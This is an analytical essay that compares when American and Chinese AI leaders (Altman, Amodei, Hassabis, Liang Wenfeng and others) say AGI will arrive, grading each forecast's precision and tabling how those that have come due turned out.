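# Dates for AGI: What American and Chinese AI Leaders Say and What Their Predictions Do

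## What counts as putting a date on AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Several companies in the United States and China aim to build it, and reporters and investors often ask their leaders when it will arrive. Some name a year, while others describe a sequence of steps or say only that it is certain to come.

In August 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that by the end of the year the company would have an internal system that he would call AGI (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, TIME). Three months earlier, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave investors what he called a timetable (时间表) at a closed meeting, according to *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), a digest of the meeting in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. The timetable had no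 dates, only an order of events that he described as a conjecture: first models that keep learning after training, then models that develop their own successors, then robots.

In The Low Down's English translation, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, investors asked two questions about when continual learning, the first of those steps, would arrive. Liang replied that nobody in the world had yet found a method that really works, and he named no date.

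A text of Liang's meeting with investors began to circulate as a PDF in July 2026. *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, warns that speech-recognition software produced the text and an AI system tidied it, so names, figures and phrasing could be wrong. It adds that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the text. However, 李 and 温 checked with an institution that had invested in DeepSeek, and it told them that the meeting took place in May and the text was genuine. An incorrect number would not be surprising, but the order of stages is much less likely to be wrong, because Liang goes on to argue that each step makes the next one easier to build.

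### The six leaders

Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dario Amodei co-founded and runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and led it until August 2026. He is now its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery business, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Hassabis therefore made any predictions in 2025 while running a laboratory with products to ship. He has since handed its daily running to Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously its chief technology officer, so he no longer has that job when he makes predictions now.

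Hassabis is also British and works in London, but I count him among the American leaders because an American company owns the laboratory and pays for its chips. Nolan (2026) noted in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The laboratory has depended on Google since the sale. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, recounts that Larry Page of Google told him he could spend the prime of his career gathering resources on Google's scale, or use Google's and start the real work at once. The laboratory's owner matters more than Hassabis's nationality for questions about what a date does for a company's funding or its standing in Washington. But if Hassabis talks about AGI differently from Altman and Amodei, his nationality or his distance from Silicon Valley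 might be part of the reason.

On the Chinese side, Liang was a hedge fund manager when he started DeepSeek in 2023 (Ma, 2025, *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*), and he is still its chief executive. Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) became chief executive in 2023 of Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group that also develops the Qwen models. Yang Zhilin is the founder and chief executive of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, January 2026). Their jobs differ in that Wu runs a large listed company with many other businesses, while Liang and Yang run young companies that do little except AI.

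### What the date is a date for

"Matches people across most or all cognitive work" is a loose definition. For its 2025 annual meeting panel *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?*, the World Economic Forum wrote of AI with the versatility to "reason, learn and innovate in any task". OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system that could do most paid jobs but never had an original scientific idea would meet OpenAI's definition but not the Forum's.

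In the longer Chinese text of the meeting, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, Liang says that people define AGI differently and that this does not stop DeepSeek from pursuing it. That is a reasonable attitude for someone who runs a laboratory, but differing definitions make predictions hard to check, since two people can look at the same system and disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI and means AI that clearly exceeds the best humans across most fields. Alibaba calls it ASI, for artificial superintelligence. Amodei prefers his own term, "powerful AI", for AI that is smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields and can work alone in many copies. He also calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Powerful AI is a much higher standard than AGI as most people use the word, because it is measured against Nobel laureates rather than ordinary workers, and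 because most definitions of AGI don't mention the number of copies.

Two leaders can therefore name the same year and expect different things to happen in it. A leader who expects AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2032 will also give different years depending on which term the interviewer uses, and may seem to have changed their mind.

### The parts of a prediction

Besides the event, a prediction has a time, a degree of confidence and a set of conditions. Here is an invented one that has all four:

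> By the end of 2030 we will probably have an AI system that can do any desk job as well as an experienced employee, if the supply of chips keeps growing.

If a speaker describes the event as something "we would call AGI" instead of a system that "can do any desk job as well as an experienced employee", the prediction sounds bolder, but the speaker decides whether it has come true, and an outsider has no way to show that it failed. Altman's August statement gives a precise date but describes the event in this way, and the system he had in mind would also be internal to OpenAI.

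AGI may have no definite starting point. An investor asked Liang whether AGI was a process without a critical point, and he agreed: "It has no critical point, but it is non-linear," in The Low Down's translation. By non-linear he meant that AI can speed up AI research, so progress may speed up too. If AGI does arrive gradually, any single date for it depends on where someone draws the line, and declining to give one may simply be consistent with that view. But Liang could still have dated a milestone along the way, most obviously continual learning.

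Small changes in the wording of the time also matter. "By the end of 2030" gives a final date, "around 2030" gives an approximate one, and "in the coming years" gives none. "As early as 2030" gives the earliest date the speaker thinks possible, but people who repeat it tend to treat it as a deadline.

The more confident a forecast is, the more a miss should count against the speaker. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of the desk-job system by the end of 2030, another gives 50%, and the system does not appear. The first had given that outcome a 10% chance and the second 50%, so the miss favours the second forecaster by five to one, though it refutes neither. The miss does not count against a third person who said only that such a system "could" exist by 2030.

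Headline writers drop the condition about chips first, and it can greatly change the forecast. Suppose the speaker puts the chance of success at 80% if the chip supply keeps growing and at zero if it stalls, and thinks the two are equally likely. The overall chance is then half of 80%, or 40%, so a reporter who quotes the 80% without the condition doubles the speaker's estimate.

Real statements often have only some of these parts. In *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, Liang tells the investors that he will certainly build AGI as long as he can keep his team together. His statement includes an event, complete confidence and a condition, but no time. He adds that other kinds of trouble would delay DeepSeek by a year at most, but he doesn't give the original date.

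### A scale for precision

The leaders seem to differ most on the time, so the scale below grades that part roughly, from 0 to 4. Its examples are invented.

| Grade | What the speaker gives | Example | When it could prove wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No claim about arrival | "Our mission is to build AGI" | Never |
| 1 | Certainty without a time | "AGI is coming" | On no particular day |
| 2 | Stages in order | "Continual learning first, then self-improvement" | When a later stage comes first |
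| 3 | A loose horizon | "Within our lifetime"; "in two to ten years" | At the far end of the horizon |
| 4 | A year or a narrow range | "By the end of 2030" | When the year or range ends, if people can agree on the event |

A grade of 4 needs a note on whether the speaker gave a probability and whether there is a test that someone else could apply. The invented sentence about desk jobs gets a 4. It has a test, though a loose one, but no numerical probability, since "probably" could mean 55% or 90%.

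Vague statements that AGI is near are hard to score. When Hassabis changed jobs in August 2026, he told his staff in a memo quoted by Axios that he felt AGI was "close at hand". On a podcast released on December 6, 2026, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". In *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Sanders (2026) describes the singularity as a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to control or understand, and notes that it has no agreed threshold or set date. Both men plainly meant soon, but both statements get a 1 because neither sets a latest date, as even "within our lifetime" does.

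Grades apply to individual statements, so one person can receive several. Altman made a grade 4 statement in August and a grade 1 statement in December. Liang's timetable is a grade 2, and his assurance about keeping the team together, from the same meeting, is a grade 1. Comparing one person's most specific remark with another's vaguest could therefore suggest a large difference between the two countries, while a different pair of remarks could suggest none.

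The scale also covers only claims about AGI and closely related concepts. Liang told the same investors that within a year it would be clear that the software ecosystem around Chinese AI chips works perfectly well. That is about as precise as anything Altman has said, but it gets no grade because it is a prediction about chips. It still shows that Liang does not avoid dates in general.

The scale measures how precise a prediction is, not how accurate or sincere. A precise prediction can be wildly inaccurate, while someone who says only that AGI is coming can be right at almost no risk. A speaker may name a year they privately doubt because investors like to hear one, or have a year in mind and keep quiet because a missed date is embarrassing. We can't tell from the wording alone which speakers mean exactly what they say, so any claim about motive needs separate evidence.

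The grades are also unevenly spaced. "Two to ten years" and "within our lifetime" both get a 3, though a company could plan around the first and hardly around the second. A claim about the order of stages could be proved wrong next year, if a laboratory built a self-improving system that still could not learn continually, while "within our lifetime" can't be proved wrong for decades. The lifetime claim still gets a higher grade than the claim about stages because only it puts some limit on when AGI will arrive.

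## The dates given by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis

Sam Altman has predicted dates for more kinds of event than Dario Amodei or Demis Hassabis, including, at different times, the arrival of AI agents, superintelligence, AGI and an automated AI researcher. Amodei has mainly predicted one event, powerful AI, and his date for it has become somewhat later. Hassabis has kept a demanding definition of AGI, and most of his estimates since 2025 have centred on 2030 or the few years after.

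The dates for few of these predictions have passed, and most of those predictions were about smaller milestones, such as how much code AI would write, rather than AGI.

### Altman from 2024 to 2025

In September 2024 Altman wrote in a personal essay, *The Intelligence Age*, that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*). He added that it might take longer. The phrase covers most of a decade, despite sounding precise. Counting from the date of the essay, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 5,000 in mid-2038. TechSpot noted that OpenAI was trying to raise between $6 billion and $6.5 billion at the time.

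The estimate differed less from OpenAI's earlier forecast than the headlines suggested. In May 2023 OpenAI had written that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, or by 2033. Three thousand days from September 2024 is late 2032, almost the same date.

That December, Altman told the New York Times DealBook Summit that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". He expected a long period between AGI and superintelligence, with most of the safety problems occurring during that period rather than when AGI arrives. Heath, then writing for The Verge, took this as an attempt to lower expectations, since OpenAI had earlier promised that AGI would "elevate humanity".

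The best-known line came a month later. In Altman's blog post *Reflections* (January 2025), he was confident that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Readers often quote this as a forecast, but it has no date and gets a 0 on the precision scale. A company can know how to build something and still need ten years to do it. The same paragraph contained a real forecast, that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using software as a person would.)

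Agents did arrive in 2025, and programmers used them. The second half of the forecast was less accurate, and some of the best evidence against it comes from OpenAI. The company wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how its staff use AI, that its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. Until June 2026, the agents' total running time in the research organization was below the total hours that people worked. Few companies had better access to agents or more reason to use them. If the change reached OpenAI's researchers in mid-2026, it had probably not reached most companies in 2025. But Altman had written "may", so the miss counts only slightly against him.

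In a February 2025 post called *Three Observations*, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and said that OpenAI generally meant a system that could tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". The definition in OpenAI's charter is stricter, since a system could match people in many fields and still not outperform them at most paid work. Altman added in a footnote that he did not mean to change the definitions in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which had a commercial stake in when AGI arrived.

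In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He said systems that could work out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and robots that could do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027.

The forecast for 2026 came true. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI's new model had helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. Later in the year, unreleased models from both Anthropic and OpenAI found mathematical weaknesses in existing encryption, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of a podcast interview with Altman. This is the clearest success among Altman's dated claims because he named the year and the kind of ability, and outsiders can check the mathematics.

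In September 2025 Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". Fortune (2025) introduced this as his boldest prediction yet about when AI would surpass human intelligence. Altman gave a clear year and expressed high confidence, but he described the event so loosely that it may already have happened. He said in the same interview that OpenAI's newest model was already smarter than he was.

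### The research intern

By then Altman was losing interest in the term AGI. In August 2025 he told CNBC that it was not very useful. On a livestream on October 28, 2025, he said OpenAI's goal was a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that the company would define what that meant "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. He described AGI as a transition already under way, not a single point.

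Altman also set a goal to reach before the automated researcher. He said "We think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). He called the two goals the core thrust of the company's research program, but warned on X that OpenAI might totally fail to meet them. The headlines used much stronger wording than "plausible". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026), for instance, later reported that he had said OpenAI "would have" such an assistant.

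On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". By a research intern it meant a system that works under a person's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. It did not describe an examination that the system had passed. It published several measures of how researchers were using agents and how often the agents succeeded:

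- By mid-August the research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor, counting a workday as eight hours.
- The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.
- The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.
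- Success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July.

Only the last of these bears directly on the definition. Spending and running time measure how much work researchers hand to agents, and an agent can run for hours without achieving anything. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise noted that the 3.1 figure does not show how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI itself warned that its computing power had grown a lot over the same period, which could account for some of the extra experiments.

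The success rates also have problems. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI also didn't say what success rate would count as a pass. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the definition, because an intern works under direction, but these tasks are shorter than the "few days" the definition mentions.

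Gear Live objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. The objection is fair, though it applies to nearly every internal company target, and OpenAI did publish figures that weaken its own case. Press accounts sometimes made stronger claims than OpenAI did. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that several teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems. OpenAI had written that attendance fell at several teams' office hours and that one team had stopped holding them.

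OpenAI probably met its modest "intern" goal on time, though outsiders have to take its word for how comfortably. The March 2028 "researcher" goal will be harder to meet. Kahn describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI reports strong progress towards it, but the researcher differs from the intern in its ability to plan, and by OpenAI's own figures high-level planning makes up only a minimal share of what agents produce for its researchers.

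### Altman in 2026

Altman's statements about AGI are hard to reconcile. In December 2025 he suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by" and complained that nobody had ever clearly defined it, Windows Central reported. In February 2026 he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to The Verge's *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

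Later that month, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. He added that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them. A couple of years is much sooner than most readings of "a few thousand days". The predictions also differ in what they describe, because an "early version" could fall well short of full superintelligence.

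*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by July Altman was saying the singularity had arrived. Five months later, in December, he said that humanity was on the eve of it. These statements conflict, so he was either using "singularity" loosely both times or had changed his mind about what it means.

His most precise claim came between those two, in the TIME article of August 2026. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article, Altman conceded to Heath that OpenAI was "not quite yet" at AGI, but gave the end of the year as the date for an internal version. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. Greg Brockman, its president, thought people might look back in two years and see this as the moment AGI was created. The reporter spent two weeks at OpenAI's headquarters and more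 than two hours with Altman, who admitted mistakes in both product direction and research. Anthropic had by then overtaken OpenAI in revenue.

Eight days after the article appeared, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared the announcement with the charter's standard for AGI. Showing that Astra met that standard would have required evidence from a wide range of occupations. At the launch, OpenAI presented demonstrations such as formatting a contract and laying out a circuit board, along with test results in science and medicine.

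Altman's own deadline is December 31, 2026. Since he decides whether an unreleased system counts, he will almost certainly be able to say he met it.

Altman's remarks of early December were vaguer. He said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). On the podcast where he spoke of the eve of the singularity, he expected future models to help invent things such as a space elevator or nanobots. But he could not say whether the advance would amount to a hundred years of progress, a thousand or something else, Sanders reported. He also called for limits on how far AI may outstrip people. In 凤凰网's translation, he added that the order of events may be very hard to predict, though the trend is certain. That remark gives no date or sequence, so it is less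 specific than the timetable Liang Wenfeng gave DeepSeek's investors.

### Amodei and the country of geniuses

Amodei defined powerful AI in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Such a system could outthink Nobel laureates, do anything a person can do at a computer, and work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, separately or together, each thinking perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. The system would not need a body, but it could direct robots or laboratory equipment through a computer.

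He thought that this could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. That prediction scores only 1 on the precision scale because it gives an earliest date but no latest one. In January 2025, he wrote in an essay on DeepSeek and export controls that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" and would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. This prediction scores 4 because it includes a degree of confidence and a condition. Two months later, in its advice to the White House on the government's AI plan, Anthropic narrowed the range to late 2026 or early 2027.

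In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the risks of powerful AI, which he defined almost exactly as before. He wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away, though it could also be considerably further off, and that he suspected it would take much less than five years. His forecast assumed that AI would keep improving as steadily as it had over the previous decade, which he considered likely but not certain.

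In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was 90% confident of a country of geniuses in a data center within ten years, and that he could hardly go higher because the world is unpredictable. His hunch was that it would take only one to three years. The 90% applies only to the ten-year forecast, so it is a mistake to report that he is 90% sure of powerful AI by 2029. He also explained why Anthropic buys less computing power than a firm belief in the earlier date would justify.

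The 2026–2027 prediction could still come true by the end of 2027. Some parts of the definition seem close to being met. Companies already run AI agents in large numbers, and the mathematical results of 2026 are good enough to earn a specialist a reputation. The experience of OpenAI's researchers suggests that independent work over days or weeks is further away, since most of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in at least once.

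In August 2023, Amodei told Patel that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person to someone who talked with it for an hour. This was clearly true by August 2026, when that period ended. The forecast looked aggressive when he made it, but it covered only conversation, not the ability to do a well-educated person's job.

### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He said programmers would still have to specify what a program should do. People still disagree about whether the 90% prediction came true because "the code" can mean several things, even though its number and September 2025 deadline make it look much easier to check than any claim about AGI.

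If the prediction was about code at Anthropic, Amodei has a good case. In October 2025 he said that the 90% figure was already true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. In February 2026 he said again that the prediction had come true in at least some places. But Anthropic's employees are unusual programmers, because they have early access to the models and strong reasons to use them.

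If the prediction means all code written everywhere, it failed. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2025 that AI was producing well over 30% of the new code at Google. Google builds its own models, so the average company was probably further behind. The share across the industry would have had to roughly triple in five months to meet the deadline.

Other people heard a prediction that companies would soon need 90% fewer programmers. Amodei told Patel that this was a misunderstanding and that the share of lines is a weak measure. If a model writes 900 of the 1,000 lines of code a team ships in a week, the team may still have spent most of that week deciding what the program should do, checking the model's lines and writing the 100 that it got wrong. The model would then have done much less than 90% of the work. The share of lines also depends on whether the team counts all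 the code the model produced or only the code the team kept.

Amodei did not mention Anthropic when he made the prediction, and most listeners would have understood "the code" to mean code in general. If he meant that, he was wrong about the date, but he was right that AI would soon write most of the code at companies like his. The narrower reading, that he meant code at Anthropic, became important only after the deadline.

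### Hassabis and the stricter test

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. He uses the human brain as his standard because it is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. Passing exams or doing most paid work would not be enough to meet this standard. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what physicists knew before Einstein's theory of general relativity could arrive at the theory. Another test is whether AI could invent a game as good as Go, rather than only play it brilliantly, as DeepMind's AlphaGo did in 2016.

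He has said that current systems lack several abilities, including long-term planning and continual learning, which is also where Liang's timetable starts. They also lack consistency, because the same model can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and then make an elementary mistake when someone rephrases a simple question. He also looks for real creativity, by which he means coming up with new hypotheses or questions as well as answering other people's. Companies have improved their models in some of these areas, so the list partly reflects what systems lacked when he made it. But a system that wrote excellent software and could not learn from last week's work would still fail his test.

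Hassabis's dates have varied more than his reputation for steadiness suggests. In 2023 he thought AGI could be a few years away, maybe within a decade. In January 2025 he said it was probably three to five years away (2028 to 2030). In March 2025 he told CNBC that many of the necessary abilities would emerge over the next five to ten years (2030 to 2035). These last two ranges, given only two months apart, overlap only at 2030. He may have been describing slightly different events, or answering quickly, as people do in interviews.

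Since then he has been more consistent. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and in January 2026 he repeated the estimate at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In May 2026 he said 2030, give or take a year.

The last two estimates share a central year but differ in confidence. A 50% chance of AGI by 2030 leaves a 50% chance that it comes later, perhaps as late as 2050, or never. "2030, give or take a year" puts most of the probability between 2029 and 2031. If Hassabis meant both literally, he became much more confident in ten months without changing the year. If AGI has not appeared by the end of 2031, that will count heavily against the second estimate but only mildly against the first.

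None of the dates Hassabis has estimated since 2025 has arrived, so his record is untested. He does get some credit for an older estimate. In 2010, DeepMind's founders thought of AGI as a twenty-year project, which also points to 2030. Very few people then expected AGI so soon, and many more do now.

### How a date outlives its deadline

Critics of AI companies often say that their leaders can never be proven wrong about AGI, because a leader can redefine the term, count a success inside the company, or move the range of years later as time passes. All three have happened, but with different leaders.

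Of the three, Altman is the main one to have redefined AGI. OpenAI's charter defined it as systems that outperform people at most valuable work, but by the DealBook interview he was saying that it might arrive while the world carried on much as before. Later he called AGI a term of little use, said the moment had perhaps already passed, and described a system that he personally would call AGI. As he made AGI sound more ordinary, he began to describe superintelligence as the event that would change everything. These changes make his AGI predictions very hard to prove wrong.

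However, Altman also set a goal that is easier to recognize than AGI, an automated research intern, and OpenAI named a month for it. He was therefore probably not aiming only to be vague. Amodei and Hassabis have not made their definitions easier to meet. Amodei used the same description of powerful AI in 2026 as in 2024, and Hassabis still requires abilities that the best models lack.

Amodei's code prediction is the clearest case of a leader narrowing a milestone to his own company. He made it about code in general but defended it with code at Anthropic. OpenAI's research intern and the AGI that Altman promised in August were internal goals from the start. They are equally hard to check because Anthropic and OpenAI choose which internal figures to publish.

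Whether Amodei's range has rolled forward depends on which of his statements one compares. In January 2025, his window ran from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. In February 2026, thirteen months later, he gave Patel a hunch that ran from February 2027 to February 2029. The near end had moved by thirteen months and the far end by fourteen, so the predicted dates were no closer than before. But the essay he published only weeks before the interview allowed for one or two years, a range that ends at the beginning of 2028, almost the same as the end of his original window. One hunch in an interview is weak evidence that he habitually pushes his forecast back. The evidence would be much stronger if he moved the range again in 2027, for example to 2028–2030.

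Altman and Hassabis have not followed this pattern. Altman's dates for superintelligence have come closer, from "a few thousand days" to a couple of years, even allowing for the word "early". Hassabis's range has narrowed around 2030 as that year has approached.

A good reply to these objections is that many of the dates looked reckless when the leaders gave them, and progress then came fast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060, so the researchers had moved towards the company leaders' dates. Altman argued similarly in *The Gentle Singularity* that someone who heard in 2020 where AI would be in 2025 would probably have found it crazier than the current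 predictions for 2030.

The reply works well against people who dismissed the idea of AGI within a decade or two. The leaders were right that large models would keep improving, and anyone who ignored their forecasts in 2023 as sales talk would have been badly prepared for 2026. The reply is a weaker defence of particular years. Fast progress raises the chance of powerful AI in 2030 and 2033 as well as in 2027, so it doesn't show which of the three men has the best date. The forecasts that have come due tend to be right about what AI can do, such as finding new mathematics, and less accurate about how quickly people adopt it, as with agents joining the workforce and AI writing 90% of the code. OpenAI's charter defines AGI partly by the work it does, so slow adoption could delay AGI in that sense too.

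The table lists the main predictions as of early December 2026. The grades come from the precision scale, and a dash marks a forecast about something narrower than AGI.

| Speaker and date | Event | Time and confidence | Grade | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Sept 2024 | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days"; possible | 3 | Not due |
| Altman, Jan 2025 | Agents join the workforce and change companies' output | 2025; "may" | – | Agents came; wider effect came later |
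| Altman, June 2025 | AI finds novel insights | 2026; likely | – | Correct |
| Altman, Sept 2025 | Models do what people cannot | By 2030; very surprised otherwise | 4 | Not due, but arguably true already |
| Altman, Oct 2025 | AI research intern | By Sept 2026; plausible | 4 | OpenAI says it met the goal |
| Altman, Oct 2025 | Automated AI researcher | By March 2028; a goal | 4 | Not due |
| Altman, Feb 2026 | Early superintelligence | A couple of years; "may" | 4 | Not due |
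| Altman, Aug 2026 | Internal system he would call AGI | By end of 2026; no probability | 4 | Due December 31 |
| Amodei, Oct 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026; could take much longer | 1 | Cannot fail on a set day |
| Amodei, Jan 2025 | AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything | 2026–2027; most likely | 4 | Open until end of 2027 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Within three to six months | – | Amodei says true at Anthropic; missed in general |
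| Amodei, Jan 2026 | Powerful AI | Much less than five years; suspects | 3 | Not due |
| Amodei, Feb 2026 | Country of geniuses | Within ten years; 90% | 3 | Not due |
| Amodei, Feb 2026 | Country of geniuses | One to three years; a hunch | 4 | Not due |
| Hassabis, March 2025 | Many of the abilities AGI needs | Five to ten years | 3 | Not due |
| Hassabis, July 2025 | AGI | By 2030; 50% | 4 | Not due |
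| Hassabis, May 2026 | AGI | 2030, give or take a year | 4 | Not due |

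## The stages described by Liang Wenfeng, Eddie Wu and Yang Zhilin

In 2024, interviewers asked Liang Wenfeng and Yang Zhilin when AGI would arrive, and both gave a time. Yang expected some form of it within three years. In 2025, Eddie Wu called AGI inevitable but did not name a year, and by 2026 Liang was giving investors an order of events. All three name years mostly for other things, such as chips, electricity and catching up with American models.

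### Liang's answer of 2024

High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, named its new AI company DeepSeek in May 2023. That month, in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Yu (2023) asked Liang whether he planned a general model or one for a single field such as finance. "We're going to do AGI," he replied. He thought language models were probably a necessary step and already showed early traits of AGI, so DeepSeek would begin with them and add vision later. He reasoned that human thought may consist largely of language, and that if so, a humanlike intelligence might develop from a language model. He didn't say when AGI might arrive, so the interview scores 0 on the precision scale. He did correctly predict that both large companies and startups would have their own language models by the following year.

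Yu interviewed him again in July 2024, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates the conversation into English. Yu asked how long AGI would take and what the main points on DeepSeek's roadmap were. Liang said it "could be two, five, or ten years" but would in any case happen "in our lifetimes".

He asserted only the second half of that answer outright, and he grew up in the 1980s, so his lifetime may well run past 2050. People usually quote the first half, which sounds like a forecast of two to ten years, but "could be" does not commit him to any of the three numbers. The answer gets a 3 on either reading. The two years ran out in July 2026, which barely counts against him. If AGI has still not arrived in July 2034, he will look too optimistic, but the claim he asserted outright will still be open.

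He also said that even people inside DeepSeek did not agree on a roadmap. The company had bet on three areas: mathematics and code, multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text), and language itself. He compared mathematics and code to the game of Go, because a computer can check the answers, which lets a system teach itself to a high level. He thought AGI might require multimodality, and DeepSeek was keeping an open mind.

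Less than two years later, he called his roadmap fairly clear and no longer gave a timeframe. He also gave multimodality less importance, describing it as a useful component, like search, that had little to do with how intelligent a model could become.

### The ladder of May 2026

Liang set out the roadmap in the opening talk of the DeepSeek investor meeting whose unconfirmed text leaked in July 2026. The Low Down translated only selected questions and answers into English, so the roadmap itself comes from the long Chinese version that the investment site Gelonghui hosts. Liang compared the development of AI to a staircase that starts from the language model:

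1. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. This was the step of 2025.
2. Agents, the step of 2026.
3. Continual learning.
4. Self-improvement, in which a model develops its own next version.
5. Embodied intelligence, meaning robots that could do housework or look after old people.

He said that each step raises the limit of what AI can do and then stops producing gains. With chain-of-thought reasoning, models surpassed the best people at competition mathematics and at programming, but this did not produce AGI. He expected agents to follow the same pattern. They would solve every problem that agents can solve, but a company would still be unable to replace an employee with one.

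He illustrated what would be missing with an example from office life. A manager says, "Ask Xiao Wang to come over." Someone who has worked there for two months knows who Xiao Wang is and where to find him. An AI system needs that information in its instructions, along with Xiao Wang's job title and anything to watch out for when approaching him. Liang thought that AI already outperformed people when it had clear instructions and the full context, but nobody can write down the full context of an ordinary job. He pointed out that the investors in the meeting had brought decades of context with them. A model that could spend two months learning the job, as a new employee does, would not need the context written out.

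No step on the staircase is called AGI. Liang said at one point that AGI would at least have to learn continually, which puts it no lower than the third step. At another point he said that, leaving robots aside, he hoped AGI could build the next version of the model, which is the fourth step. The two statements are compatible, since the first gives a minimum requirement and the second expresses a hope.

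### Why each step should make the next one easier

Liang argued that no step was wasted, because agents depend on chain-of-thought reasoning, which depends on a language model. His more important argument is about labor. A model that could learn continually would be a much better research assistant and would help DeepSeek build self-improving models sooner. Those models could then do most of the work of developing robots. If researchers started with robots, they would have to do that work themselves, which he called hard and tiring. He said his preferred order would let DeepSeek reach the robot stage without overtime.

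He added that the company already worked partly in this way. He said DeepSeek wanted each new model to be useful first to its own staff, because that would speed up work on the next one. He admitted that this was "an odd narrative" (in The Low Down's translation) for a company that sells its models to others. He also said that AI could so far help only alongside people. OpenAI's figures from the same summer likewise showed its agents doing a great deal of research work but often needing someone to step in.

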